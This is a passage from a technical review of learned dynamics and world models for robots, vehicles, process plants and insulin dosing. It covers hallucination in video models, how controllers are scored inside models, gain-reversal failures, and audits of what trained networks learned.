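The outcome scores are probably too high. In the fruit task, the statements also cover untouched fruit, so a prediction in which nothing moves still earns points. Duan and colleagues tested the scoring by replacing real images with earlier ones that contradicted a statement. The outcome score fell by only 68 percent on average, which suggests that the language model marked about a third of the wrong images as correct. The scoring is still a reasonable way to compare models, because people who watched pairs of predictions beside the real video agreed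 with the benchmark's rankings in about nine cases out of ten.

The scores count false successes and false failures equally, so the benchmark's averages show that predicted outcomes are often wrong but not how often a model predicts success when the robot failed. The missed fruit is only one example of that error.

### Three kinds of hallucination

Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, investigated why such errors occur. They use "hallucination" for a prediction that looks plausible but differs from what would happen. Their data set contains 427 hours of video from 210 simulated tasks, including ones with robot arms, walking machines, mazes and arcade games. Because the tasks are simulated, they could return to any of them and collect more data. They trained a model with 350 million weights on 200 of the tasks and kept ten for later tests.

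They distinguish three kinds of hallucination by the part of the model that fails:

- In perceptual hallucination, the model misrepresents the scene before it predicts any motion. Given an unfamiliar maze, for example, it may put the agent and the goal in the right places but draw the walls of a maze from its training data.
- In action-marginalized hallucination, the model largely ignores the commands. Hansen and Wang detect this by shuffling the commands between examples. If the prediction error rises by less than 10 percent, the commands had little influence.
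- In scene-diverging hallucination, a long prediction comes to include impossible events, such as a ball that jumps back into play after a point in the game Pong.

Ignoring commands is an especially serious fault in a video model used to test controllers, because the model then produces similar videos for good and bad controllers.

Hansen and Wang propose three warning signals, which need no labelled examples or extra training. The model represents each image as a compressed code. The round-trip signal turns a predicted code $\hat z$ into an image, encodes that image again and measures the change:

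$$u_r = \| \hat z - \text{Encode}(\text{Decode}(\hat z)) \| .$$

A code that does not correspond to any familiar image tends to change a lot. The model refines each prediction in several steps, and a second signal measures how much the estimate still moves in the later steps. The third measures how far the results spread when the prediction is repeated with different random noise. Hansen and Wang divide each signal by the typical amount of motion in the scene, since fast scenes raise all three.

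On 9,000 test sequences from the training tasks, each signal had a correlation of about 0.80 in magnitude with the accuracy of the predicted video. Hansen and Wang also measured how well the signals detect two of the failures, on the scale used earlier for failing plans, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect:

| Signal | Commands ignored | Scene diverges |
|---|---|---|
| Round-trip change | 0.887 | 0.919 |
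| Movement in later refinement steps | 0.868 | 0.939 |
| Spread between repeated predictions | 0.873 | 0.934 |
| Motion in the scene alone | 0.803 | 0.927 |
| Distance to the nearest training examples | 0.814 | 0.731 |
| Number of training frames | 0.596 | 0.534 |

The scores in the right-hand column are less impressive than they look. Hansen and Wang count a scene as diverging when the prediction is no better than a frozen copy of the last real image. A frozen image is hard to beat when little moves, so the amount of motion alone predicts this label almost perfectly, and the division makes motion part of all three signals. The signals outperform motion alone more clearly at detecting ignored commands.

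### Is hallucination a coverage problem?

Hansen and Wang conclude that a model hallucinates mainly because its training data contain too few states and actions similar to those it is given. If so, developers can prevent hallucination by changing the data, without a new type of network.

The best evidence comes from experiments in which they changed the data. The original training favoured tasks with long recordings, such as Atari games. When Hansen and Wang drew examples equally from every task instead, all three warning signals fell and the predictions became more accurate, by an amount equivalent to about 18 percent less squared error. They then adapted the model to the ten unseen tasks with 50 new runs per task and used it for planning. The results depended on who had chosen the actions in those runs:

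| Source of the 50 runs per task | Planning score |
|---|---|
| No new runs | 0.276 |
| No action at all | 0.163 |
| Random actions | 0.228 |
| Actions with a high round-trip signal | 0.325 |
| Human players | 0.362 |
| Trained expert controllers | 0.362 |
| All sources combined | 0.390 |

Each single source supplied the same number of runs, so the kind of data mattered more than the amount. Adding uninformative runs made the model worse for planning. However, each score averages only three test runs per task, so small differences may be due to chance.

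The coverage hypothesis can explain almost any error after the fact, because someone can always say that the data lacked a sufficiently similar example. A stronger test would define coverage in advance and check whether it predicts the errors. The detection table includes two simple definitions, and neither predicts errors especially well. The number of training frames is barely better than guessing, and the distance to the nearest training examples is a weaker predictor than any of the three signals. A definition that accounts for variety might do better, because a thousand frames of one repeated movement cover very little. Hansen and Wang leave open whether their findings hold for much larger models or for data from real robots.

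Some errors also occur because the video lacks the necessary information. *WorldArena 2.0*, a benchmark that adds touch to video prediction, notes that contact, force and slip cannot be reliably inferred from images alone. A dry glass and a slightly oily one may look identical until one slides out of the gripper. More video would teach the model how often glasses slip, but it would need another sensor to predict whether a particular glass will.

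### Failures that nobody records

If the coverage hypothesis is right, models will be least reliable on rare accidents, because recordings contain few of them. Suppose a robot has a certain accident once every 1,000 hours on average. A 427-hour recording then has about a 65 percent chance of missing the accident. The chance is about 97 percent for the 30 hours of video that Duan and colleagues collected to train models on the G2.

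Drawing examples equally from every task can't add an accident that the recordings lack, so developers would have to record new data. In Hansen and Wang's method for doing this, the robot carries out the actions whose results the model seems least able to predict. This is harmless in a simulator, but near people, developers would be deliberately running commands with unknown consequences.

Developers can easily stage and repeat minor failures, such as a robot arm missing a piece of fruit or spilling water. Duan and colleagues made about 20 percent of the attempts in their training runs failed or clumsy ones, so that the models would not associate every command with success. The models still got many outcomes wrong, but nobody trained a version without the failures to measure how much they helped. Developers can't record hundreds of examples of an arm striking a child, so they would have to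 use dummies, or a physics simulator whose own accuracy would then need checking.

The warning signals could still help with accidents missing from the data, since a tester could discard any simulated run in which they are high. But Hansen and Wang tested them on ordinary recorded sequences. When Tian and colleagues tested novelty detectors on plans selected by a search, the best scored only 0.63. A controller trained inside a model might therefore also learn to favour errors that trigger no warning.

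### Impossible and unsafe instructions

A bias towards success shows up more directly when the requested task is impossible. *RoboTrustBench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests seven video models on 1,207 pairs, each consisting of an image of a robot and a written instruction. The models take text instead of robot commands, so there is no recorded run to compare with, and people or language models judge the videos. In 228 pairs, the instruction conflicts with the image or with physics, for instance by naming an object that is not in the image.

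The models often showed the task succeeding even when the instructions were impossible. When told to move a white cup that was not in the image, two of them added one to the video. Human raters scored Kling 2.6, a commercial model, at 0.84 out of 1 for task completion on ordinary instructions and 0.73 on impossible ones. A controller tested inside such a model could appear to succeed at a task that is impossible in the real scene.

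Another 101 pairs contain a request for something destructive, such as breaking an object or attacking a person. Human judges rated each video from 1 to 5 on how well it avoided the unsafe behaviour. Kling averaged 1.3 for damage to the surroundings and 2.0 for attacks on people, and Google's Veo 3.1 Fast averaged 2.3 and 2.6. Each average comes from ten videos.

Whether a low rating is a fault depends on what the model is for. If a robot will copy the predicted video, a model that leaves out the attack is safer. If an engineer uses the model to test what a controller's commands would do, the model should show the attack, because leaving it out would make a dangerous controller look harmless. The invented cup is a fault in both uses.

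### Turning predicted videos into robot actions

Fan, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Wow, wo, val! A Comprehensive Embodied World Model Evaluation Turing Test*, checked predictions by having a real robot act them out. A video model received an image and a written task and predicted a video of the robot doing it. A second network, trained on real recordings, then estimated the commands that would produce the movements in the video, and the robot executed them. The success rates over nine tasks were:

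| Model | Success on the real robot |
|---|---|
| WoW-wan | 40.74% |
| WoW-cosmos2 | 18.52% |
| Kling | 9.88% |
| Cosmos-Predict2 | 8.64% |
| Hailuo | 2.47% |
| CogVideoX, Cosmos-Predict1, Wan2.1 | 0% |

How real a video looks is a poor guide to whether a robot can reproduce the movement it shows. Hailuo had the highest overall score on the study's measures of video quality, physics and planning, and was among the best at convincing people that its videos were real, but those videos almost never led to a completed task. Videos from the two WoW models, which were trained on robot data, led to completed tasks much more often.

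However, the success rates combine the errors of two networks. A video might show a possible movement that the second network translated into the wrong commands, particularly if the video differed in style from the real recordings that network had trained on. The test also measures whether a model can propose a useful movement, which is a different skill from predicting the result of a given command.

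### Scoring controllers inside a model

In the tests so far, the commands or the video were fixed before the robot moved. A controller in use reacts to the images it receives, so testing one inside a model requires a loop in which the model predicts an image, the controller chooses a command based on that image, and the model uses the command to predict the next image. In *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation*, Wang, Syed and colleagues (2026) compared controllers' scores in this loop with their scores on a real two-armed robot.

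Researchers trained a separate video world model for each of four tasks: pushing a T-shaped block, threading a rope through clips, placing a mug on a plate and sweeping up a pile of pieces. They trained each model on about 600 recordings of people operating the robot, which took one person around six hours to collect. They then tested four types of controller, at several stages of training, starting each from the same 20 arrangements in the model and in reality. The correlation between scores in the model and scores in reality was between 0.85 and 0.99, depending on the task.

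This is good evidence that a video model can identify the better of two controllers, at least for the tasks and starting positions in its training data. *GigaWorld-1*, a study of using world models to evaluate robot controllers, reports that consistency over long predictions and accurate response to commands matter more than short-term realism. The models in *WorldOracle* were weak on consistency over long predictions.

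A high correlation does not show that the model's scores are accurate. Suppose three controllers score 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 on the real robot and 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 in the model. The correlation is 1, but an engineer who approves every controller with a predicted score of at least 0.7 will approve the one that scores 0.5 on the real robot. Wang and colleagues found slightly higher scores in the model than in reality on three of the four tasks. An engineer could correct a stable bias with some real trials, but would have to repeat them for each new task or type of controller.

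The model was also useful for training. People operated the simulated robot to record demonstrations, and Wang and colleagues trained controllers to imitate them. A controller called Diffusion Policy averaged 87.9 percent with 100 simulated demonstrations per task and 90.3 percent with 100 real ones. Another controller, ACT, did slightly better with simulated data than with real data, but a large pretrained one, π0.5, scored 73.1 percent with simulated data and 88.8 percent with real. Because people chose the commands, no algorithm was searching for the model's errors, as one would be in reinforcement learning inside the model.

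### Prediction errors and harm

Like the failure rates in the planning experiments, these scores are not accident rates. A replay of fixed commands cannot show whether a controller would notice a missed grasp and try again or carry on as if it held the object. The loop used by Wang and colleagues can show this, but their scores measure only progress on the task. A controller earns one point for grasping the mug and one for placing it on the plate, and it would not lose points if the robot's elbow hit someone.

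The trials are also far too few to estimate the rate of rare accidents. Even if a controller succeeded in all 20 real runs, its true failure rate could be as high as 14 percent at 95 percent confidence. Running it 20,000 times in the model would reduce the uncertainty about its predicted failure rate but not the model's error, which only real runs can measure.

*Do World Models Make Better Robots? (2026)*, a survey of 160 benchmarks, found only four that test what happens when a robot acts on a world model's predictions. Dangerous behaviour is even harder to test this way because running unsafe instructions on a physical robot could hurt someone, which Li and colleagues give as a reason for judging only videos.

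## Results from physical robots, vehicles and industrial plants

A wrong prediction can damage a physical machine, so researchers seldom let a neural dynamics model control a machine by itself. In the best-documented trials on drones and cars, the network predicts one part of the motion that is hard to describe with equations, and a conventional controller does the rest.

### Landing a drone

Close to the ground, the air that a drone's rotors push down adds lift. Shi, Shi and colleagues (2018), in *Neural Lander*, trained a network to predict this ground effect. They wrote the drone's motion as

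$$m\dot v = mg + R f_u + f_a ,$$

where $m$ is the mass, $v$ the velocity, $g$ gravity, $f_u$ the rotors' thrust, $R$ the drone's orientation and $f_a$ every other aerodynamic force. They weighed the drone and measured its thrust on a test bench. An expert pilot then flew it by hand for about six minutes, at heights from 5 centimetres to 1.5 metres, and Shi and colleagues calculated $f_a$ at each moment by rearranging the equation. A network with four hidden layers learned to predict $f_a$ from the height, velocity, orientation and motor commands. In flight, a conventional tracking controller worked out the total force it needed and subtracted the network's prediction to get the thrust.

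The baseline was the same controller with $f_a$ set to zero. Over ten take-offs and landings, the baseline's final height was off by 13 centimetres, while the version with the network reached the ground. The network also reduced sideways drift by as much as 90 percent. In another test, the drone flew an ellipse partly over a table, crossing the edge where the ground effect disappears abruptly. A network trained on flights near the table reduced the height error from 15.3 to 2.7 centimetres.

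These results depended on limiting the network's Lipschitz constant, which Shi and colleagues did by rescaling each layer's weights during training. Without this limit, the network could produce unexpected commands that crashed the drone. The conventional controller couldn't prevent this because the network's output went straight into the thrust command. The limit also made the predicted forces smoother at descent speeds of 1 to 2 metres per second, which the training flights had not covered. Smoother predictions make extreme commands less likely, but they can still be wrong.

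Shi and colleagues also prove a bound on how far the drone can stray from its planned path. The bound is proportional to the network's largest error over all relevant states. As with the worst-case errors discussed earlier, nobody can determine that error from a flight log.

### Flying in strong wind

Wind changes from minute to minute, so a correction learned once is not enough. O'Connell, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Neural-Fly Enables Rapid Learning for Agile Flight in Strong Winds*, split the wind force into a learned part and a part that the drone updates as it flies:

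$$\hat f = \phi(x)\,a .$$

The network $\phi$ describes how the force depends on the drone's own motion and motor commands, and it stays fixed in flight. The short list of coefficients $a$ describes the current wind. The controller continually adjusts these coefficients using the drone's distance from its path and the error in the predicted force. Training used 12 minutes of flight data, two minutes at each of six wind speeds up to 6.1 metres per second. A standard autopilot, PX4, continued to control the drone's orientation.

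O'Connell and colleagues flew a 2.6-kilogram drone around a figure-eight in a wind tunnel and compared several controllers. The nonlinear controller corrects for wind slowly, by accumulating past errors. INDI and L1 are adaptive methods that quickly estimate the unexplained force from recent motion, without a learned model. The table gives each controller's mean distance from the path in centimetres. The last column gives results for wind that varied between about 6 and 11 metres per second.

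| Controller | No wind | 4.2 m/s | 8.5 m/s | 12.1 m/s | Varying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonlinear | 10.8 | 9.9 | 14.7 | 21.6 | 28.2 |
| L1 | 4.2 | 5.2 | 11.1 | 21.3 | 11.6 |
| INDI | 6.3 | 5.9 | 8.2 | 10.1 | 10.3 |
| Neural-Fly, constant instead of network | 5.0 | 5.7 | 6.9 | 11.2 | 12.1 |
| Neural-Fly, network from another drone | 3.4 | 4.4 | 5.9 | 9.4 | 8.0 |
| Neural-Fly | 2.9 | 3.7 | 5.3 | 8.7 | 6.9 |

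Neural-Fly had the smallest error in every wind, including winds twice as fast as any in its training data. Another version differed only in using a constant in place of the network $\phi$, so comparing the two isolates the benefit of learning. A network trained on a lighter drone of a different shape worked almost as well, which suggests that the coefficients can make up for a moderately wrong network.

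The benefit shrank well outside the training data. Neural-Fly's error was 54 percent smaller than INDI's with no wind but only 14 percent smaller at 12.1 metres per second. O'Connell and colleagues flew the drone through gates with about 10 centimetres to spare, but in winds of at most 4.9 metres per second, which was within the training range. At 12.1 metres per second, the average error on the figure-eight would have taken up most of that clearance.

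### Cars near the limit of grip

Tyre forces are hard to predict when a car is close to sliding. *Model-Structured Neural Networks to Control the Steering Dynamics of Autonomous Race Cars* (2025) notes that tyres, suspension and aerodynamics behave differently with wear, temperature and weather. *Neural Network Tire Force Modeling for Automated Drifting* (2024) notes that on a car set up for drifting, the patch of rubber touching the road also changes size and position as the wheels turn.

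A physics-based controller also needs an estimate of the road's friction. Nathan Spielberg and colleagues at Stanford tried to remove this requirement by giving a neural network the car's recent states and commands, from which it could infer the friction. They trained the network on 200,000 physics-generated trajectories and on real driving at a California racetrack and an icy test track near the Arctic Circle, according to Stanford University's *Stanford autonomous car learns to handle unknown conditions* (2019). The network replaced the physics model that calculated the basic steering command, while a conventional feedback controller still corrected the car's deviations from its path.

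On the dry racetrack, the Volkswagen GTI performed about as well with the network as with the physics model, although the network was not given the friction value. Spielberg's 2022 talk, *Leveraging ML for Vehicle Control in Academia and Industry*, reported that the network tracked the path better, but Spielberg's 2021 thesis, *Leveraging learning for vehicle control at the limits of handling*, calls the two comparable, so any difference was probably small. The network had a clearer advantage in predicting motion from a mixture of dry-road and low-friction data. A physics model with a single average friction value did worst on this data because the value was wrong for both surfaces. Stanford University reports that the network did not perform well in conditions missing from its training data.

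Spielberg later used such a network inside MPC to plan the car's motion, not only to suggest a steering angle. The baseline was strong because it was MPC with a physics model tuned separately for each test track. The neural version did about as well on high-friction surfaces and better on low-friction ones, and in an ice-racing test it kept the car within 20 centimetres. But Spielberg's thesis warns that the network gives its predictions with complete certainty even in situations for which it has no data, and MPC plans as if they were exact. Spielberg therefore trained another network to estimate the uncertainty, so the planner could avoid manoeuvres whose results it could not predict well.

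### A small robot on two surfaces

*Model-based reinforcement learning with neural network dynamics* (Nagabandi and Kahn, 2017) describes a 10-centimetre, six-legged robot whose entire dynamics model was a network trained on 17 minutes of random movement. The controller used model predictive control (MPC) with randomly generated command sequences. The robot followed paths at high speed and did best on the surface it had trained on. A model trained on both carpet and styrofoam did worse than one trained only on the surface in use.

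This is probably because the network received only the current state and command. The same command moves the robot differently on carpet and on styrofoam, and a network that cannot distinguish the two surfaces learns something in between. Spielberg's network could use the car's recent motion to distinguish ice from asphalt. More varied data can therefore make a model worse if it cannot determine the conditions from its inputs.

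The robot needed little protection from bad predictions because it is light and carries little energy. It weighs about 30 grams and can run at up to 2.7 metres per second, which gives it a maximum kinetic energy of about 0.1 joules. A car controlled in the same way would need some other means of limiting the damage from bad predictions.

### More accurate steering models, slower laps

A more accurate model does not necessarily control a machine better. *Benchmarking Empirical and Learning-Based Approaches for Feedforward Steering Control in Autonomous Racing* (Jank, Piccinini and colleagues, 2026) compares four ways of calculating the steering angle a race car needs for a given sideways acceleration. The tests took place in a simulator, but its parameters come from a full-scale race car, and the team has checked it against real races. The rest of the system consisted of an MPC planner and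 a conventional feedback controller.

The baseline, which the team has also used on real cars, is a sum of simple linear terms. The new empirical method adds a fitted correction to the angle that geometry alone would require:

$$\delta = \frac{a_y\, l}{v_x^2} + (k_1 v_x + k_0)(c_3 a_y^3 + c_1 a_y),$$

where $a_y$ is the sideways acceleration, $v_x$ the speed, $l$ the distance between the axles, and the other four letters are fitted constants. The learned methods were a network structured around vehicle physics and an LSTM. Jank and colleagues fitted the empirical correction and both networks to 26 simulated laps driven with the baseline, and measured prediction error on one further lap. They then raised the acceleration limits until the car strayed more than 2.2 metres from its path.

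| Steering model | Prediction error compared with baseline | Best lap |
|---|---|---|
| Linear terms (baseline) | – | 57.9 s |
| Fitted correction | 17.0% lower | 57.7 s |
| Structured network | 39.1% lower | 58.2 s |
| LSTM | 39.7% lower | 58.2 s |

The networks predicted steering most accurately but gave the slowest laps, and the car left its path at lower acceleration limits with them than with either empirical method. The ranking was mostly the same when Jank and colleagues switched off the feedback controller. The difference appeared on the way into corners, where both empirical methods overestimate the steering angle needed under braking and so turn the car in earlier. The networks predict a smaller, more accurate angle, so the car turns later.

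The lap times show that errors in one component can compensate for the behaviour of others. The team had tuned the baseline by hand for stability at high acceleration, and a more accurate replacement can lose that stability. An engineer who replaces a model in a working controller therefore has to test the whole system again. The lap times differ by less than 1 percent and come from one simulated circuit, so they do not show that empirical models are better in general.

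### Walking robots trained inside a model

Legged robots are a harder test because a network can predict the motion of the whole body. *Robotic World Model* (Li, Krause and Hutter, 2025) trained a recurrent network on 6 million simulated steps of a robot's motion, then used reinforcement learning to train a walking policy on the network's predictions, 100 steps, or two seconds, at a time. The policy ran without further training on two real robots, the four-legged ANYmal D and the humanoid Unitree G1. It sent target angles to the joints and did not use the learned model.

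Li and colleagues report that the policy scored 0.90 for following speed commands, the same as a policy trained directly in a physics simulator. They say that well-tuned policies from the best simulators still perform better. Videos also show the robots staying upright after unexpected impacts, but there is no count of trials and falls. Since the network learned from simulated data, its success on hardware also depended on how well the original simulator matched the robots.

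Training was the risky part. Early on, the predicted rewards were higher than the true ones because the policy exploited small errors in the model. When Li and colleagues continued to update the model and the policy together, the simulated robot averaged more than 20 failures, such as collisions. They therefore did not attempt this on a real robot, which would also need a way to get up after each fall.

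A follow-up tries to avoid those failures by learning from recordings alone. In *Offline Robotic World Model* (Li, Krause and Hutter, 2025), five copies of the network's final layers each predict the next state, and the training reward falls when they disagree:

$$\tilde r = r - \lambda u ,$$

where $r$ is the ordinary reward, $u$ the disagreement and $\lambda$ the weight of the penalty. The weight had to be well chosen. With $\lambda$ at 0.5 or less, policies did well inside the model but collided or failed to walk when tested outside it. At 2 or more, they often stood still. A weight of 1 worked, but an engineer would have to find the right value again for another robot or task, and the penalty gives no warning when it is too small.

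Li and colleagues also recorded about an hour of a real ANYmal D walking within a virtual fence. Before each new speed command, a conventional safeguard program calculated where the robot would end up and rejected the command if it would take the robot outside the fence. The resulting policy walked on the real robot, and they present it as learned without a physics simulator. In their appendix, however, they report that the penalty and real recordings alone were not enough for fully stable learning, partly because the recordings did not show when the feet touched the ground. They recommend adding simulated data.

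### An audit of the walking model

Singh (2026), in *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, independently rebuilt this model from the released code and data. Singh had no robot, so the study tested whether policies trained inside the learned model could walk in a separate physics simulation of the ANYmal D. On a scale from 0 to 1, standing still scores 0.069 and the policy that Li and colleagues released scores 0.942.

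Two new policies trained inside the released model walked, with scores of 0.61 and 0.57. Singh then made 18 versions of the model by training it a little further on data from the test simulation. All 18 predicted the robot's motion better than the original at one and eight steps ahead, but 13 of them produced failing policies. As few as 20 additional training updates were enough to cause failure. The three versions with the lowest one-step error all produced failing policies.

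A more useful check was to take a policy already known to walk, run it inside each version of the model, and measure how well it followed its commands. This ranked the 19 models, including the original, much better than prediction error did. But the other 18 were derived from the original, so the check may only measure how far each had moved from it. The check also requires a working policy, which a team building its first model may not have.

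The original recording, which contains 10,000 steps of walking and no falls, helps explain other failures. Singh trained new models on it, and policies trained in those models fell in all 80 test runs, while the models predicted a fall in at most 0.2 percent of runs. A policy that leads to a fall can therefore look safe throughout its training. This is the problem of unrecorded accidents described earlier for video models, here with ordinary falls on flat ground.

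Singh also tested how well the disagreement $u$ measures prediction error. Larger values of $u$ generally went with larger errors, with a rank correlation of 0.90 at 100 steps, where 1 would be a perfect ranking. But $u$ underestimated the size of the error by a factor of about 7 after one step and 42 after 368 steps. A training algorithm can still use $u$ to avoid doubtful predictions, but an engineer can't treat it as a safety margin in centimetres.

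The audit covers one robot with one gait, and its simulated physics may differ from the real ANYmal D's. Singh also trained the policies for less time than Li and colleagues did, and acknowledges design mistakes in some of the models built from scratch. The hardware trials did succeed, but the audit shows that their success was fragile, because a small change that improved the usual accuracy figures could stop the policies from walking.

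### Reversed signs in process plants

Chemical plants and refineries used MPC long before robots did, and suppliers have sold versions with neural models since the 1990s. Processes there often respond slowly, so a controller has time to correct for a moderately inaccurate prediction. Engineers worry more about a model that gets the sign of the gain wrong, where the gain is the change in the output for each unit of change in the input. A model with this fault, called gain reversal, predicts that the output will move in the wrong direction.

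Suppose that opening a reactor's cooling valve by one percentage point lowers its temperature by 0.5 °C, so the true gain is $g = -0.5$. A controller measures how far the temperature is above target, $e$, and uses the model's gain $\hat g$ to calculate the valve movement that should remove the error, $\Delta u = -e/\hat g$. If the controller waits for the temperature to settle, the new error is

$$e' = e + g\,\Delta u = \left(1 - \frac{g}{\hat g}\right) e .$$

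With a somewhat inaccurate gain of $\hat g = -0.4$, an error of 2 °C becomes −0.5 °C and then about 0.1 °C, so feedback corrects the model's mistake. Now suppose that the network's training data covered valve openings from 40 to 60 percent, and that below 40 percent its fitted curve bends the wrong way, giving $\hat g = +0.4$. Low production has brought the valve down to 38 percent when the reactor becomes 2 °C too hot:

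| Move | Valve before | Valve after | Temperature above target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38% | 33% | 4.5 °C |
| 2 | 33% | 21.75% | 10.1 °C |
| 3 | 21.75% | 0% (shut) | 21 °C |

The controller should have opened the valve by four points, but it closed the valve, measured a higher reactor temperature and closed the valve further. Each move also took the plant further from the training data, so the model could not recover.

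Making the controller more cautious would not prevent failure when the estimated gain has the wrong sign. If the controller makes only a fraction $\alpha$ of each calculated move, each move multiplies the error by $1 - \alpha g/\hat g$. When $g$ and $\hat g$ have the same sign, a small enough $\alpha$ makes the error shrink, however inaccurate the estimated size of the gain. When the signs differ, the factor is above 1 for every positive $\alpha$, so the error grows with each move, and a smaller $\alpha$ only slows that growth.

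A model can also learn the wrong direction for an effect, even within the range of its training data. Operators open a cooling valve because the reactor is hot, so open valves often coincide with high temperatures in an ordinary plant log. A network trained on that log may learn that opening the valve heats the reactor. Its predictions would match the log well, but a controller using it would rely on a correlation created by the operators' actions. Engineers can measure the true effect with a planned test in which they move the valve independently of the temperature.

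Engineers can also build the correct sign into the network. Consider a small network that predicts the settled temperature from the valve opening $u$:

$$\hat T(u) = c_0 + a u + \sum_i c_i \tanh(w_i u + b_i).$$

The slope of $\tanh$ lies between 0 and 1, so the slope of the whole curve can never exceed

$$a + \sum_i \max(0,\; c_i w_i).$$

If training keeps this number below zero, the model predicts that opening the valve cools the reactor at every setting, including settings absent from the training data. At those settings, only the direction of the response is guaranteed. The model may still predict a response several times too large or too small, but a cautious controller can tolerate that error.

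The constraint is dangerous if the real response changes sign. In a furnace with a fixed supply of air, more fuel raises the temperature until the oxygen runs out, after which extra fuel cools the flame. A model forced to predict that fuel always adds heat would lead the controller to keep adding fuel to a furnace that is short of air. The constraint therefore depends on an engineer knowing the sign of the response over the whole operating domain, and it would also need a limit on fuel relative to air. Passive and energy-conserving networks still need these safeguards, because a correct energy balance does not by itself determine the sign of every response.

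### Accidents and missing evidence

Published trials are a poor basis for estimating how often learned models cause harm, because researchers have more reason to publish a controller that works than one that fails. Published failures also often get little space. Shi and colleagues mention the crash that happened without a Lipschitz limit in one sentence and do not say how many flights it took. Li and colleagues report the collisions from simulated training in an appendix. Companies that run plants have even less reason to publish their operating logs.

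The trials are also short. O'Connell and colleagues measured each controller over six laps in each of five winds, which comes to about three minutes of flight. That is long enough to show that one controller tracks a path better than another, but too short to find a failure that happens once in a thousand hours.

Accident reports have a different weakness, since investigators usually start from the damage and have to infer the cause. If the motorised arm hits its barrier, the brake may be worn, a sensor may have reported the position late, or the model may have overestimated the braking. To distinguish these causes, an investigator needs the measured states, the commands and the exact version of the model in use. The investigator can then run the model from the state measured shortly before the collision, using the recorded commands, and compare its prediction with what happened.

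A large prediction error would still not prove that the model caused the accident. The investigator would also have to show that the controller would have chosen a different command if the prediction had been correct, and that this command would have taken effect soon enough to avoid the collision. In the racing tests, for example, the baseline predicted the steering angle less accurately than either network, yet kept the car on its path at higher acceleration limits. If a machine does not record its model's predictions, investigators may blame the brake, the operator or "the software", and a search for accidents caused by learned dynamics models would miss the accident.

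## Studies of what a trained model has learned

A network can match a plant's log and still predict the opposite of a command's real effect, as in the cooling valve example in the previous section. Researchers have looked for this fault in trained networks, and the clearest case comes from medicine, where the command is a dose of insulin.

### Two networks that predict blood glucose

Insulin lowers blood glucose. People with type 1 diabetes can't make enough of it, so they inject it or wear a pump. Too little leaves glucose high, which damages the eyes, kidneys and nerves over time, and too much can cause a seizure, coma or death. A network that forecasts glucose to help choose doses is a dynamics model, with glucose as the state and insulin as the command.

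Prendin, Pavan and colleagues (2023), in *The importance of interpreting machine learning models for blood glucose prediction*, trained two LSTMs on six weeks of one woman's records and tested them on ten later days. Each had a single layer of 64 units and received her glucose, insulin and carbohydrate intake every five minutes. The second also had a fixed filter that converted insulin doses and meals into estimates of the insulin still active in her body and the carbohydrate she had yet to absorb.

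| | Raw inputs | Filtered inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error, 30 minutes ahead (mg/dL) | 21.43 | 21.67 |
| Typical error, 60 minutes ahead (mg/dL) | 33.16 | 33.45 |
| Effect of insulin on predicted glucose | Mostly raises it | Mostly lowers it |
| Extra insulin advised after a meal, 30-minute model (units) | 0 | 4.3 |
| Time in the healthy range, 30-minute model | 60.9% | 80.7% |

An engineer who compared only the errors would have slightly preferred the network with raw inputs, which had learned that insulin raises glucose.

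### How SHAP divides up a prediction

Prendin and colleagues found the wrong sign with SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), a method that divides a prediction among its inputs. It comes from a rule in game theory for sharing a team's winnings among the players. Let $v(S)$ be the average prediction when only the inputs in the set $S$ are known. As a program reveals the inputs one by one, $v$ moves from the overall average to the actual prediction, and each input gets credit for the change it causes. The credit depends on the order, so SHAP averages over all possible orders. For input $j$ out of $M$ inputs, this gives

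$$\phi_j = \sum_{S \not\ni j} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{j\}) - v(S)\big].$$

In a linear model with independent inputs, an input's SHAP value is its coefficient times the input's value minus its average. If each unit of insulin lowers the prediction by 10 mg/dL and the average dose is 1 unit, a dose of 4 units has a SHAP value of −30 mg/dL.

The raw-input network probably learned the wrong sign because people usually inject insulin when they eat, and inject more for larger meals. Suppose someone always takes 1 unit for every 10 grams of carbohydrate, each gram raises glucose by 4 mg/dL, and each unit lowers it by 30. A meal of $c$ grams then raises glucose by $4c - 30(c/10) = c$. A model in which carbohydrate does nothing and each unit of insulin *raises* glucose by 10 also predicts $10(c/10) = c$. Both models fit the log perfectly, and more data of the same kind can't show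 which is right. In system identification terms, the input is not persistently exciting. Separating the two effects requires records of doses without meals, or of meals with unusual doses.

### What the wrong network advised

Prendin and colleagues put each network into a simple program that suggests extra insulin. Two hours after a meal, if glucose is above 180 mg/dL, the program tries several doses $i$ and picks the one with the lowest cost

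$$J(i) = \big(\hat g(i) - 120\big)^2 + 10\,i^2,$$

where $\hat g(i)$ is the glucose level that the network predicts after that dose. Suppose that the prediction without extra insulin is 200 mg/dL. If the network predicts that each unit lowers glucose by 10, the best dose is about 7 units. If it predicts that each unit raises glucose by 10, both terms grow with the dose and the best dose is zero, however high the patient's glucose is.

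The raw-input network never suggested any insulin in the five eight-hour periods tested. In the example Prendin and colleagues plot, the patient's glucose stayed too high for about six hours. The other network would have suggested two doses that brought it down sooner.

The mistake did limited harm because the program ran only when glucose was high. If a pump used the same network while glucose was falling, it could give insulin to try to raise glucose, a medical version of the gain reversal described for process plants.

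The estimated benefit of the better network is uncertain because it comes from one patient, chosen for her unusually complete records, and from a simulator in which insulin lowers glucose by design. The sign error doesn't depend on the simulator, and larger studies have found it too.

### Changing the dose and watching the prediction

An engineer can also check the sign without SHAP by changing the dose in the model's input and seeing which way the prediction moves. Namazi and Shakeri did this with several forecasting models in *From Prediction to Practice* (2026). They trained the models on simulated patients whose insulin came from an automated pump controller, then changed the planned insulin and compared each model's response over four hours with the simulator's. When they changed the steady background insulin, several models predicted the wrong direction in more than 90 percent of cases.

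Random guessing would be wrong about half the time, so these models had probably learned a consistent but false relation. The likely cause is the same as for the cooling valve, since the pump controller gives more insulin when glucose is high or rising. One model had a different fault. It forecast each quantity separately, so its glucose prediction could not respond to insulin.

Predicting the correct sign of a dose's effect was not enough to ensure good dosing. Some models were better at predicting the effect of single doses, but when Namazi and Shakeri used them to choose a dose, the chosen dose often carried a higher risk in the simulator than the best available one.

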